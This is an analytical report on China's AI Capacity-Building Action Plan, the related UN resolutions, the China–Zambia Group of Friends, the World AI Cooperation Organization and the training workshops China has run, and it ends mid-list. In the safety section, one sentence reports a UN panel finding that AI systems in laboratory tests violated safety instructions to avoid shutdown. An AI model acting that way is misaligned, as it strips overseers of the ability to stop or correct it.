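# China's AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All and the Group of Friends at the United Nations

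## The UN resolution and what the Action Plan promises

The AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All (the Action Plan) is a Chinese government offer to help developing countries build, use and regulate artificial intelligence. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced it at UN headquarters in New York on 25 September 2024, at a meeting that China hosted with Zambia. That December, to support the plan, the two countries launched the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building, an informal group of UN member states. The plan grew out of a General Assembly resolution that China had proposed earlier in 2024.

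### The AI divide

Both documents concern the AI divide, the gap between countries that can develop and use AI and those that cannot. In 2025 the United States housed 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and all other countries together 10%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. China is in an unusual position because it counts itself part of the Global South, the political grouping of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, yet it is also one of the two countries with most of this computing power and most of these models.

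Access to a chatbot does not close the gap. The panel's scientists warn that a country that relies on foreign models and cloud services may gain the use of AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. AI capacity-building therefore means helping a country gain the skills, infrastructure, data and institutions it needs to develop, use and regulate AI. The UN Secretary-General's report on funding this work, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), divides it into "foundations" (computing power, data sets, models and skills) and "enablers" (a national strategy and international cooperation). For the least equipped countries, the first step is to get a little local computing power supplemented by cloud services, some usable data, and people who can adapt existing models.

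In 2024, 59% of UN member states had no national AI strategy, and among the least developed countries the share was 84%. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven major AI governance initiatives. In July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out that a third of humanity was still offline, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

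### From the Global AI Governance Initiative to the resolution

China began its diplomacy on AI governance with a statement of principles. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum for the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Five days later China's UN ambassador asked the Secretary-General to circulate it as a General Assembly document. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) briefly sets out how China thinks countries should develop and govern AI. Under its principles, all countries should have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, power or political system. China opposes "drawing ideological lines" and disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that probably refers to American export controls on chips. The final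 paragraph calls for helping developing countries and bridging the gap in AI, which later became the focus of the Action Plan.

The United States brought a resolution on AI to the General Assembly before China did. On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first on AI, which American diplomats had drafted and more than 120 states co-sponsored. China was a co-sponsor but joined only at the last minute, according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024). The resolution is best known for its theme of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but it already included capacity-building. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024), President Biden's adviser presented this as a response to developing countries' priorities and added that protecting human rights must be central to how anyone develops and uses AI.

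China then introduced a resolution on capacity-building alone. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024 as resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. Wang later said it had 143 co-sponsors. Independent reports by ABC News (*UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*) and Razdan (*China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*) also put the number above 140.

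In the resolution, the Assembly encourages states to include AI capacity-building in their national development plans and to invest in it. It encourages developed countries, and developing countries "in a position to do so", to offer more policy exchanges, technical assistance, training, joint research laboratories, capacity-building centres, and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". UN agencies are to provide tailored help. The Assembly also asks states to attend to linguistic diversity in the data used to train large language models, and to counter algorithmic bias. One paragraph calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On the day of adoption, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, drew on that paragraph to criticise a proposed US Treasury rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI, telling reporters that such measures did not foster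 an inclusive business environment.

The resolution covers only the non-military domain and, like nearly all General Assembly resolutions, is not binding. Its verbs are "encourages" and "calls upon". It also provides no new money. The Assembly urges others to increase financing, but asks UN agencies to act within their "respective mandates and resources" and the Secretary-General to report on developing countries' difficulties "within existing resources". Writing as head of the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, Correa (2024) welcomed the text in *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building*. He named the disparity in resources among the main obstacles to carrying it out, since closing the gap would take substantial investment. Two years later, there was still no global fund for AI, only recommendations for one that Guterres promised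 to present soon.

The United States supported the Chinese resolution despite the two countries' technology rivalry. Nate Evans, the American mission's spokesperson, said that negotiators had shaped the text to advance the approach Washington had set out in March, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. The wording partly supports his account. The Assembly reaffirms resolution 78/265 in the preamble, repeats the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", and pairs equal opportunity with respect for intellectual property. That spring the Biden administration had resisted proposals to put the UN at the centre of AI governance, as Devex reported in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*. In the July resolution the Assembly supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, which the UN has long had,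 but makes no such claim about governing AI, so Washington could sign it without conceding much. Bloomberg called the exercise "largely symbolic".

The United States probably would not sign today. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the UN's scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. An American diplomat told the Assembly that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

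### Wang Yi's speech

According to the Chinese foreign ministry, high-level representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations attended the September 2024 meeting. In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, Wang (2024) called implementing the resolution "the priority now" and set out three principles for global AI governance.

On the principle of a comprehensive and balanced approach, Wang argued that ethics, safety, standards, capacity-building and institutions belong together, and that a selective approach is neither advisable nor feasible. In practice, this is an argument against international talks that cover safety but leave out development. The fair and "for-all" principle is that AI is a common asset of humanity and that nobody should "erect walls, decouple or discriminate", or use AI to maintain hegemony. The principle of multilateralism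 is that AI governance belongs within the UN framework, with every country taking part. Wang added that judging "based solely on one's own values" creates only division.

Most of this repeats the Global AI Governance Initiative of the year before. The new element was an offer of help, with a list.

### Five goals and ten actions

The Action Plan is a short document that opens with a paragraph of principles, then lists five goals and ten unnumbered actions. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN* reproduces the English text in full. China does not say which action serves which goal, but Wang's speech and the overlap in wording make the pairing fairly clear.

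| Goal | What China offers | Form of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Develop AI infrastructure with other countries and build joint laboratories | "is ready to" |
| Industrial use | Cooperate on AI models and their use in poverty reduction, health care, farming, education and manufacturing | "is ready to" |
| Industrial use | Apply AI to green development, climate change and biodiversity | "is ready to" |
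| Industrial use | Establish an international cooperation platform and build open-source communities | "is ready to" |
| Literacy and training | Hold short and medium-term training programmes and share teaching resources | "will", with no number or date |
| Literacy and training | Strengthen cooperation on human resources and hold ten workshops and seminars | "will", by the end of 2025 |
| Literacy and training | Spread public knowledge of AI, with a focus on the digital rights of women and children | "is ready to" |
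| Data | Develop language and data resources and act against racial, algorithmic and cultural discrimination | "is ready to" |
| Data | Improve data infrastructure and promote fair use of global data | "is ready to" |
| Safety | Align AI strategies and share practice in testing, evaluation, certification and regulation | "is ready to" |

On paper the plan's coverage is good, with some counterpart to every item on the Secretary-General's later list of foundations and enablers. The AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All*, a commentary by Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist who sat on the UN's advisory body, supports the plan. Zeng argues that infrastructure rightly comes first because many poorer countries lack it. He says training respects each country's right to grow its own talent, on the principle of teaching people to fish,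 and that data must come from local sources if the resulting systems are to serve local cultures. He also describes the September meeting as the first concrete action on capacity-building under the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that member states had adopted a few days earlier.

"Concrete" is generous, though. Only one promise has both a number and a date: the ten workshops and seminars, "primarily aimed at fellow developing countries", by the end of 2025. Anyone can count workshops. Even here there is slack, because China sets no minimum length, attendance or content, and a two-day seminar would count as much as a month's course. The first workshop, in Shanghai in early September 2024, seems to fall outside the ten, since China promises them as "building on" it. (A later section takes up whether China met the target.)

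China says that it "will" hold training programmes, a firmer verb than it uses almost anywhere else, but a single course would fulfil that promise.

A few of the remaining offers would produce something that can be verified, such as a joint laboratory, a cooperation platform or a body of training text in an under-served language. None of these has a deadline, so China cannot be late in delivering them. The other offers express willingness to cooperate on models, climate, data infrastructure or policy, and almost any meeting or memorandum could count as delivery. The plan has no budget or reporting requirement, and it does not list partner countries or name a responsible ministry.

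Such vagueness is normal in a diplomatic text, and there is a decent argument for it. Countries' needs differ, the resolution calls for respect for national priorities, and a donor that fixed the details in advance would invite complaints that it had not consulted anyone. But the plan's firm promise is for workshops, which are cheap. Its offer on infrastructure is a single open-ended sentence with no quantities, even though the divide is widest in computing power.

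Some of the goals also have no corresponding action. Under data, China proposes to promote the "orderly and free" flow of data across borders and to explore a global data-sharing platform, but neither idea appears among the ten actions. The same is true of the safety goals.

### What the texts say about rights

The phrase "human rights" appears five times in the capacity-building resolution, three times in the preamble and twice in the operative paragraphs. States are to develop and use AI "in full respect, promotion and protection of human rights and international law". Human rights and fundamental freedoms "must be respected" in international cooperation on capacity-building.

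It does not appear in the Action Plan. The plan's principles are "sovereign equality, development orientation, people-centred, shared benefits and inclusiveness", along with cooperation among many parties. Later in the plan, China proposes more specific protections. It would protect personal privacy, eliminate racism, discrimination and algorithmic bias from data sets, and advance the digital rights of women and children.

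The difference is probably not an oversight, since the phrase is also missing from Wang's speech and from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which refers instead to the "rights and interests of humanity" and to the equal rights of countries. The resolution had to win the support of the whole Assembly, including the United States, which wanted rights at the centre, whereas China wrote the plan, the speech and the initiative alone. Wang's objection to judging by "one's own values" suggests that the omission reflects a preference for assistance without political conditions. The difference also matters because a list of protected interests is narrower than a general standard. Privacy and non-discrimination do not cover, for instance, a government's use of AI to track its critics or censor what they write. In resolution 78/265, the Assembly went further and called on states to "refrain from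 or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law (AGORA, *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49*, 2024). Neither the July resolution nor the plan has an equivalent clause.

The Action Plan does, however, begin with a commitment to "fully implement" the capacity-building resolution, which incorporates the resolution's rights clauses by reference. Because the plan is an offer of training and laboratories rather than a statement of norms, its drafters might reasonably leave the norms to the text they cite. The wording in the resolutions also has little effect by itself. *UN*, a response to the March resolution from the freedom-of-expression group ARTICLE 19, welcomed its consistent references to human rights and called its safeguards "a useful menu of options". States can choose whether to adopt these safeguards, and neither resolution appoints anyone to check.

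The omission is decent evidence of how China prefers to frame AI cooperation, but weak evidence of what happens in a Chinese-run course or a jointly built data centre. The course syllabus or the data centre contract would be better evidence of that.

### Safety and human control

In the safety goal, China supports global risk assessment frameworks, standards and a governance system for AI "under the framework of the U.N." These should be interoperable, so that one country can use another's assessments, and should take developing countries' interests into account. China also proposes joint risk assessment of AI research and applications, and work on technologies and policies to address the risks.

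The matching action is narrower. China offers to align strategies, hold policy exchanges, share its practices in testing, evaluation, certification and regulation, and "jointly address" risks. It does not offer to jointly assess any particular system or to open Chinese models to foreign testers, and it does not say which UN body would host the frameworks.

Wang went further in the speech, saying that China is improving its laws and regulations and "making sure that AI is always under human control". In context, this describes China's own conduct. The Global AI Governance Initiative has a more general version, that organisations researching and developing AI should ensure it always remains under human control. But "control" could mean that a person approves each important decision, that operators can shut a system down, or that the system reliably does what they intend. These are different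 engineering problems, and China does not specify which it means. Neither the speech nor the plan contains a technical method for any of them.

It would be unfair to make too much of that, because no diplomat in 2024 could have cited a proven technique for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. In July 2026 the United Nations scientific panel reported that reliable methods were still lacking, and that AI systems in laboratory settings had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. But the plan could have included any of several more modest measures that the Assembly had already listed in resolution 78/265: testing before deployment, channels for users and third parties to report faults and incidents, labels on AI-generated content, and human review of automated decisions.

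China does offer to share testing practice, which would meet a need if it materialised. The panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also found that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse. It gives the example of a scam in East Africa that runs through mobile money in a local language. Testers in the region are better placed to catch such a scam than testers in Beijing or San Francisco.

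The plan's support for open-source AI makes such testing more urgent. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves, a government can run the model on its own machines, keep sensitive data at home and adapt the model to local needs. The developer cannot later withdraw access. But anyone else with the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot detect or prevent this. China responds to this risk in the Action Plan by calling on countries to build open-source communities "in a responsible manner", but does not explain what that would require.

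## The Group of Friends and the bodies around it

The Action Plan has no secretariat. Instead, China has the Group of Friends at the UN. Wang proposed the group when he presented the plan, and Zambia co-chairs it.

### What a group of friends can do

At the UN, a "group of friends" is an informal circle of states that promotes a cause. Dozens exist, on subjects from mediation to road safety. A few ambassadors can start one just by agreeing on a name, booking a conference room and inviting their colleagues. The group is not based on a treaty, takes no binding votes and has no budget of its own, so the members that want an activity have to pay for it.

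Members of a group of friends can compare positions before a negotiation, draft joint statements and bring in experts to brief diplomats. This saves some work for small missions, which cannot follow every AI process in New York. The sponsor gets a regular occasion to gather other countries around its agenda. But the group cannot adopt a General Assembly resolution, instruct a UN agency or require a member to spend money. Its conclusions are not UN decisions, even when it meets in a UN conference room.

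Lingua Sinica, a site that tracks Chinese diplomacy and media, describes the Group in *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* as a follow-up mechanism to both the capacity-building resolution and the Action Plan. That fairly describes its purpose, but the Assembly did not create the Group and does not control it.

### The meetings

The first meeting took place at UN headquarters on 3 December 2024. More than 80 countries besides the two hosts sent representatives, including the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Brazil and Egypt, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. The office of the UN's technology envoy also attended. The UN's listing, *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2024), confirms the date and title but gives no attendance figure. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, said the Group would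 build partnerships and take practical action, and repeated Wang's line that AI must stay under human control. Neither China Daily nor Lingua Sinica reports a joint statement or a work plan.

In April 2025 China and Zambia sent questionnaires to UN members and international organisations, asking what they wanted from the Group. Fu (2025), in *Opening Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, called the replies "very encouraging" and promised regular activities in response. He did not say how many governments answered or what they asked for, information that would have been the best available evidence of demand.

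Fu spoke on 6 May 2025 at the Group's next known event, a side event to the UN's annual forum on science, technology and innovation. *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN*, a report by the state broadcaster CGTN, puts attendance at more than 70 countries, plus international organisations. The third organiser was the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an official federation of scientific societies. CAST's *UN Hosts Meeting on AI Capacity-Building Cooperation* (2025) gives a combined total of more than 70 countries and organisations, represented by just over 100 people, so the number of countries may have been somewhat below 70.

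The ambassadors of Zambia, Costa Rica and Spain spoke, as did the deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. Two Chinese engineers, one from a petroleum research institute, presented applications of AI. The agenda also included open-source AI, the digital transformation of traditional industry and engineering skills for Africa.

This event did produce a document, the organisers' two-page summary, United Nations' *From Divide to Synergy* (2025). It ends with five "key recommendations for action". Two repeat phrases from Fu's opening remarks almost word for word, including the call to "conduct more practical exchanges and cooperation on AI capacity-building". Another is to use AI to "bridge ancient wisdom with modern innovation". The summary is better read as the hosts' account of the discussion than as a position of the Group. The event lasted 75 minutes,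 speeches included, which left hardly any time to negotiate a text, and the organisers do not say that participants adopted it.

A year later, on 5 May 2026, Fu and Zambia's ambassador, Chola Milambo, co-chaired a special meeting on AI and engineering skills. More than 120 people attended, from over 50 countries and international organisations, according to CAST's *Special Meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2026). China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang. Amandeep Gill, the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, argued for international cooperation on policy, science and capacity-building. Chinese scientists again gave the technical talks, on topics including deep-space computing and disaster prevention. Luo Hui of CAST said the aim was to move from "framework consensus" to work on particular sectors, which suggests that most of the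 discussion so far had been general.

By then the Group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, according to *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2026). Only three of the four meetings are easy to identify, and Fu did not make clear whether his total included the one he was addressing. He also announced a workshop in Zhejiang province with the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, planned for the end of that month. The May 2026 meeting appears to be the Group's latest.

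Fu said that the Group had grown "from strength to strength", but the attendance figures show no growth and, if anything, suggest a decline. Over 80 countries attended the launch, compared with just over 50 countries and organisations at a session on engineering in 2026. The comparison is rough, because the organisers counted in different ways and a session on engineering will draw fewer diplomats than a launch.

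### Attendance and membership

None of these figures is a count of members. The Chinese and UN accounts of the meetings report who came, but none of them lists the members or explains how a country joins. The United States sent someone to the first meeting, for example, but that is no evidence that it joined, because a diplomat can attend an open meeting just to find out what China is doing. When Fu refers to representatives of "member states" at the workshops, he may well mean members of the UN.

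China and Zambia are the only countries that can confidently be identified as members. The lack of a membership list matters little for a discussion forum, but more when someone cites 80 countries as supporters of China's approach to AI.

### Zambia's part

Zambia had already worked with China on the plan, having co-hosted the September 2024 meeting at which Wang presented it, and as co-chair it continued that partnership. It sent a senior official from its finance and planning ministry to the launch rather than a technology minister. China Daily identifies the official as Emmanuel Pamu, while Lingua Sinica names Prudence Kaoma. Since then, Milambo has been Zambia's main speaker in the Group.

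No Zambian official seems to have explained publicly why the country agreed to co-chair the group, but there are some clues. Milambo's mission already knew the subject because it had led the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact with Sweden's mission. In May 2025 Milambo praised China's readiness to share its expertise and described Zambia's work with China as a model for other developing countries, as China Daily (2025) reported. Zambia also has a practical need for computing power. At a Chinese briefing in July 2026, its cyber counsellor, Moses Jeres, said that computing power was the binding constraint for most African countries and that promises of access to it were "of real consequence", according to China Daily (2026). As a small country, Zambia has a better chance of being heard on this issue by co-chairing a group with China, one of the two largest owners of computing power,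 than by acting alone.

China's interest is easier to guess. An African co-chair makes the Group look less like a Chinese project, and Milambo can speak about what African countries lack in a way that Fu cannot. But the work does not look evenly split, because the workshops have taken place in China and a Chinese association helped organise both of the later New York events. Milambo has not simply echoed his partner. In May 2026 he insisted that capacity-building "is not a transfer, it is a partnership" (Zhang, 2026, *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI*).

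### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a much more formal intergovernmental body for AI, with a treaty and permanent staff. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026, with its seat in Shanghai. Guterres attended the ceremony, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

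Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026) reported that the first signatories included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Zambia was one of the African signatories. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That made 37, and by November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. The list of 37 in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a note from SESEC, Europe's standardisation office in China, does not include the United States, Japan, India or any member of the European Union.

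Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, gives the fullest independent description of the agreement, going through it article by article. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. It is meant to build capacity, match countries that need AI products and services with countries that can supply them, encourage open-source development, and align national strategies, governance rules and technical standards. It is also meant to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI governance.

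A Council of all members will meet in plenary at least once a year to take decisions, which a Secretariat will carry out. The Council has a quorum of two-thirds of its members and is supposed to decide by consensus. If consensus fails "after every effort has been exhausted", two-thirds of those present and voting can carry a decision. A member can therefore be outvoted, which cannot happen in a group of friends. Magliveras thinks the organisation could in time issue legally binding principles on AI without a further treaty. This is only a possibility, but the organisation would then make rules as well as provide training.

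Members will pay annual contributions on a scale adapted from that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into classes, including a special class for the poorest. The Council may also adjust contributions for a country's level of development. The organisation can accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort its purposes, and it can earn revenue from joint projects. Nobody has yet announced a budget. The rules allow China or Chinese companies to pay for much of the work, which seems likely because the typical member is a developing country.

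The agreement establishing the organisation enters into force only after three ratifications, not on signature. China's legislature approved the first on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China had taken the lead and was still working to set the organisation up, as quoted in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). No other signatory, including Zambia, is known to have ratified the agreement, so the organisation probably does not yet exist in law.

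Magliveras points out that the organisation could start work after only three ratifications, but with three members it would hardly be multilateral. The other signatories do not become members until they ratify, so the number of ratifications over the next year or two will be a better measure of support than the 38.

### The UN-promoted network of centres

The Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which links universities, research centres and civil-society organisations, began work in Geneva on 5 July 2026, eleven days before the Shanghai ceremony. A UN advisory body had recommended such a network, and Saudi Arabia and Kenya then called on other states to help them build it, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026), a record of a session in India that February. Fourteen countries had nominated institutions by the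 time of that session. At the launch, the total was 19 countries and nearly 30 centres and organisations, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026).

That center, at Fudan University in Shanghai, is China's founding member and opened in July 2025 with support from the city government. By its own account, it led the core preparations, which included planning the interim secretariat and drafting operating rules. Other participants emphasize different contributors. At the February session, the UN's representative began the account with Saudi Arabia and Kenya, and an Indian official credited the technology institute IIT Madras with "the initial steps". Fudan's part was probably substantial, but the network is not a Chinese creation in the way that the Group and the Shanghai organisation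 are.

Governments nominate the members. Germany's foreign office, for instance, nominated the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. HIIG (2026) describes a network still in an "early, constitutive phase", whose members are to pool expertise, computing capacity, data sets, models and training materials. Each centre lists what it can provide to the others on an "offer sheet". One centre, in Saudi Arabia, reported that 6,000 women from 86 countries had completed its 26-hour online AI course within a year. The network also plans blueprints for countries without a centre.

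No account of the launch includes a budget, and the value of the offer sheet depends on the offers listed on it. At a Shanghai forum later that month, a Cambodian member, Chuor Porchourng, named missing infrastructure and cultural bias in training data among the bottlenecks, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026). A network of universities can help with the data but is less likely to supply computing power on the scale countries need.

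China has publicly welcomed the network. Its deputy ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, attended the network's launch and offered to help expand its partnerships, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026).

### One task, three bodies

| | Group of Friends | World AI Cooperation Organization | Global Network of Centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None | Treaty, awaiting ratifications | Cooperation framework signed by institutions |
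| Members | No list in the accounts of its meetings | States; 38 founding members by China's count | Nearly 30 centres and organisations from 19 countries |
| Money | None of its own | Annual contributions, approved gifts, project revenue | No announced budget; centres offer their own resources |
| Tasks | Meetings, exchange of views, workshops | Capacity-building, matching supply and demand, aligning rules and standards | Sharing expertise, computing, data, models and training |

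On paper, the Shanghai organisation could do everything the Group does, and it would have a staff and an income. But China has not said that the organisation will replace the Group. In May 2026, two months before the signing, Fu promised more practical cooperation within the Group. At the July briefing he presented the new organisation as a complement to the UN's work and called the UN "the main channel" for governing AI. China Daily's report of that briefing does not mention the Group's future.

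The Group and the organisation currently run side by side, with China and Zambia in both. Once the organisation has members and money, it would make sense for China to move practical projects there and keep the Group for diplomacy in New York. Countries can attend the Group's meetings without signing anything, an advantage the organisation lacks. France, Spain and Costa Rica have attended, and none was among the 37 countries that had signed the Shanghai agreement by August.

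## The workshops, the training and other help delivered

China's firmest promises in the Action Plan were about training, which also has the fullest record of delivery. One of the better-documented courses ran in Shanghai from 11 to 25 April 2026, for 21 people from 12 developing countries, including Pakistan, Indonesia, Ethiopia, Kenya and Rwanda. China's science ministry hosted it, and the China Internet Network Information Center, which manages the .cn domain, organised it. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which helped with the course, gives these details in *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026).

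The ministry treats the course as part of a wider scheme of technical training for developing countries, so it probably paid most of the cost. The center does not say who covered flights and hotels, how the organisers chose participants or what jobs the participants did at home.

Eighteen lecturers taught the course, and the center names 17 of them. Eight of the 17 spoke about industrial applications, such as steelmaking, seismic exploration and AI in smartphones. Four of those eight worked for Chinese companies, including ByteDance and MiniMax. Another five covered economic strategy and theory, including an associate dean of Fudan's School of Marxism who discussed AI and China's model of governance. One lecture was on technical standards. Participants also visited Fudan, the payments company Ant Group and an industrial supplier.

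This looks more like a tour of the Chinese AI industry than a technical course. The center mentions no practical exercises, exams or certificates. It reports that participants left with a "deeper awareness" of China's industry and governance framework, and that several wanted to do joint research with Chinese institutions.

Participants had to do more in a 15-day course in Shenzhen, which Harbin Institute of Technology ran in response to a call from the science ministry. Around 20 people attended from eight countries, including Egypt, Ghana, Nepal and Russia. They worked in groups on AI projects for industries in their home countries, presented the results and received certificates. They also visited eight companies.

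### The workshops and the target of ten

The foreign ministry runs its own series of shorter workshops, mainly for officials. The first took place in Shanghai in early September 2024, a few weeks before Wang announced the Action Plan. Nearly 40 countries attended. The UN Secretariat co-hosted it, although the state-run Global Times mentions only UN participation.

The second workshop ran for six days at Tsinghua University in Beijing in May 2025. China Daily counted 37 representatives from 35 developing countries. CGTN's *Foreign officials impressed by China's AI advances at Beijing workshop* (2025) gives 34 countries and international organisations, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2025) gives "nearly 40" countries and regional organisations. The small differences probably come from how each source counted organisations such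 as the African Union.

The third workshop was held in Shanghai that October. Officials from over 20 countries attended, according to *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026) gives a more exact count of 38 participants from 21 countries. Over six days they heard about governance, ethics, industrial applications and education. They also toured robotics centres and medical institutions and took part in cultural activities, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025).

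In 2026 the range of hosts widened. The workshop that Fu had announced to the Group of Friends opened in Zhejiang in late May, with the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs as a partner. In August the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology taught 50 Uzbek schoolteachers for a week, as 孙 reported in *50名乌兹别克斯坦教师在港科大（广州）完成AI专题研修* (2026). In September China held another official workshop at Peking University. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, announced it without giving an attendance figure.

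| Date | Place | Host or organiser | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September 2024 | Shanghai | China, with the UN Secretariat | Nearly 40 countries |
| 12–17 May 2025 | Beijing | Foreign ministry, at Tsinghua University | 37 people from 35 countries (China Daily) |
| 20–25 October 2025 | Shanghai | East China Normal University, in the foreign ministry's series | 38 people from 21 countries (Yao) |
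| 11–25 April 2026 | Shanghai | Science ministry | 21 people from 12 countries (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance) |
| Late May 2026 | Zhejiang | Group of Friends, with the UN | No figure |
| Date not given | Shenzhen | Harbin Institute of Technology | About 20 people from 8 countries (Harbin Institute of Technology) |
| August 2026 | Guangzhou | Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) | 50 people from Uzbekistan (孙) |
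| 7–12 September 2026 | Beijing | China, at Peking University | No figure |

The table is not complete. A Fudan researcher writing for the World Internet Conference (2026) mentions new courses for Southeast Asian, Central Asian and Arab countries since the start of 2026, but gives no dates or numbers.

China had promised ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. In May 2026 Fu said it had held three, with nearly 200 participants. An Egyptian official, Ahmed Saleh, had counted the same three in October 2025 and called the pace "remarkably fast". One of them, held in September 2024, came before the promise, so two counted toward the ten.

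A looser count that included short seminars at any ministry or university might come closer. But the other courses in the table took place after the deadline, except perhaps the one in Shenzhen, for which the university gives no date. Another possible candidate is a session on 23 October 2025 at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which is affiliated with the UN's industrial development agency. Bi (2025) reports in *AI for all* that officials from Zambia, Egypt, Brazil and elsewhere attended. The session took place in the same week as the third workshop and may have been one of its outings.

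China probably missed the target. Its officials would have had good reason to announce that they had met it, but Fu told an audience of diplomats in May 2026 that the total was three. Other ministries may have held enough seminars in 2025 to make up the difference, but confirming that would require a list of them.

Fu's participant count is also a little puzzling. The May and October 2025 workshops account for about 75 people, which leaves about 120 for the first workshop. That would be about three from each country, which is plausible for an opening event. Alternatively, Fu may have included people other than the foreign participants.

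The World Internet Conference's courses should be counted separately from the Chinese government's ten, even though the organisation says its training academy responds to the UN's call for AI capacity-building. It is an international organisation based in Beijing, and its founders include Chinese companies and the mobile industry's trade association. In April 2026 it taught nearly 40 people from 16 countries and regions about AI and cybersecurity in Hong Kong, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). China Daily (2026) reported that in July it held a course on AI and digital trade in Xi'an for officials and industry leaders from developing countries.

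### The Progress Report

At the Global Governance Forum in Xiong'an in October 2026, China published the Progress Report, its own account of the Action Plan's first two years. Only official summaries of it seem to be publicly available. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, told reporters that the report covers results, practical experience and "vivid cases". He also said that China had kept its word, but he gave no figures for workshops, participants or projects and described none of the cases.

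The summary does include some lessons. Access to technology is the starting point, and independent development is the goal. Cooperation should follow the recipient's needs and rely on open source, and both sides should plan and build it together. Countries should expand the supply of models, data, skilled people and other elements in a coordinated way.

These principles are sensible but hard to disagree with, and they do not obviously draw on past failures. Guo does not name computing power among the elements, although it may fall under "other". Zambia's ambassador, Milambo, had listed it first that May when he warned that gaps in computing power, data and financing could widen the disparity between rich and poor countries, China Daily reported.

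Guo also said that every country has a right to the "foundational capabilities for independent AI development", according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). Attending a six-day workshop is a very early step towards those capabilities.

### The pledges of July 2026

President Xi made three new promises at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, and they have more numbers in them than the original plan. Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026) lists them:

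- 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years;
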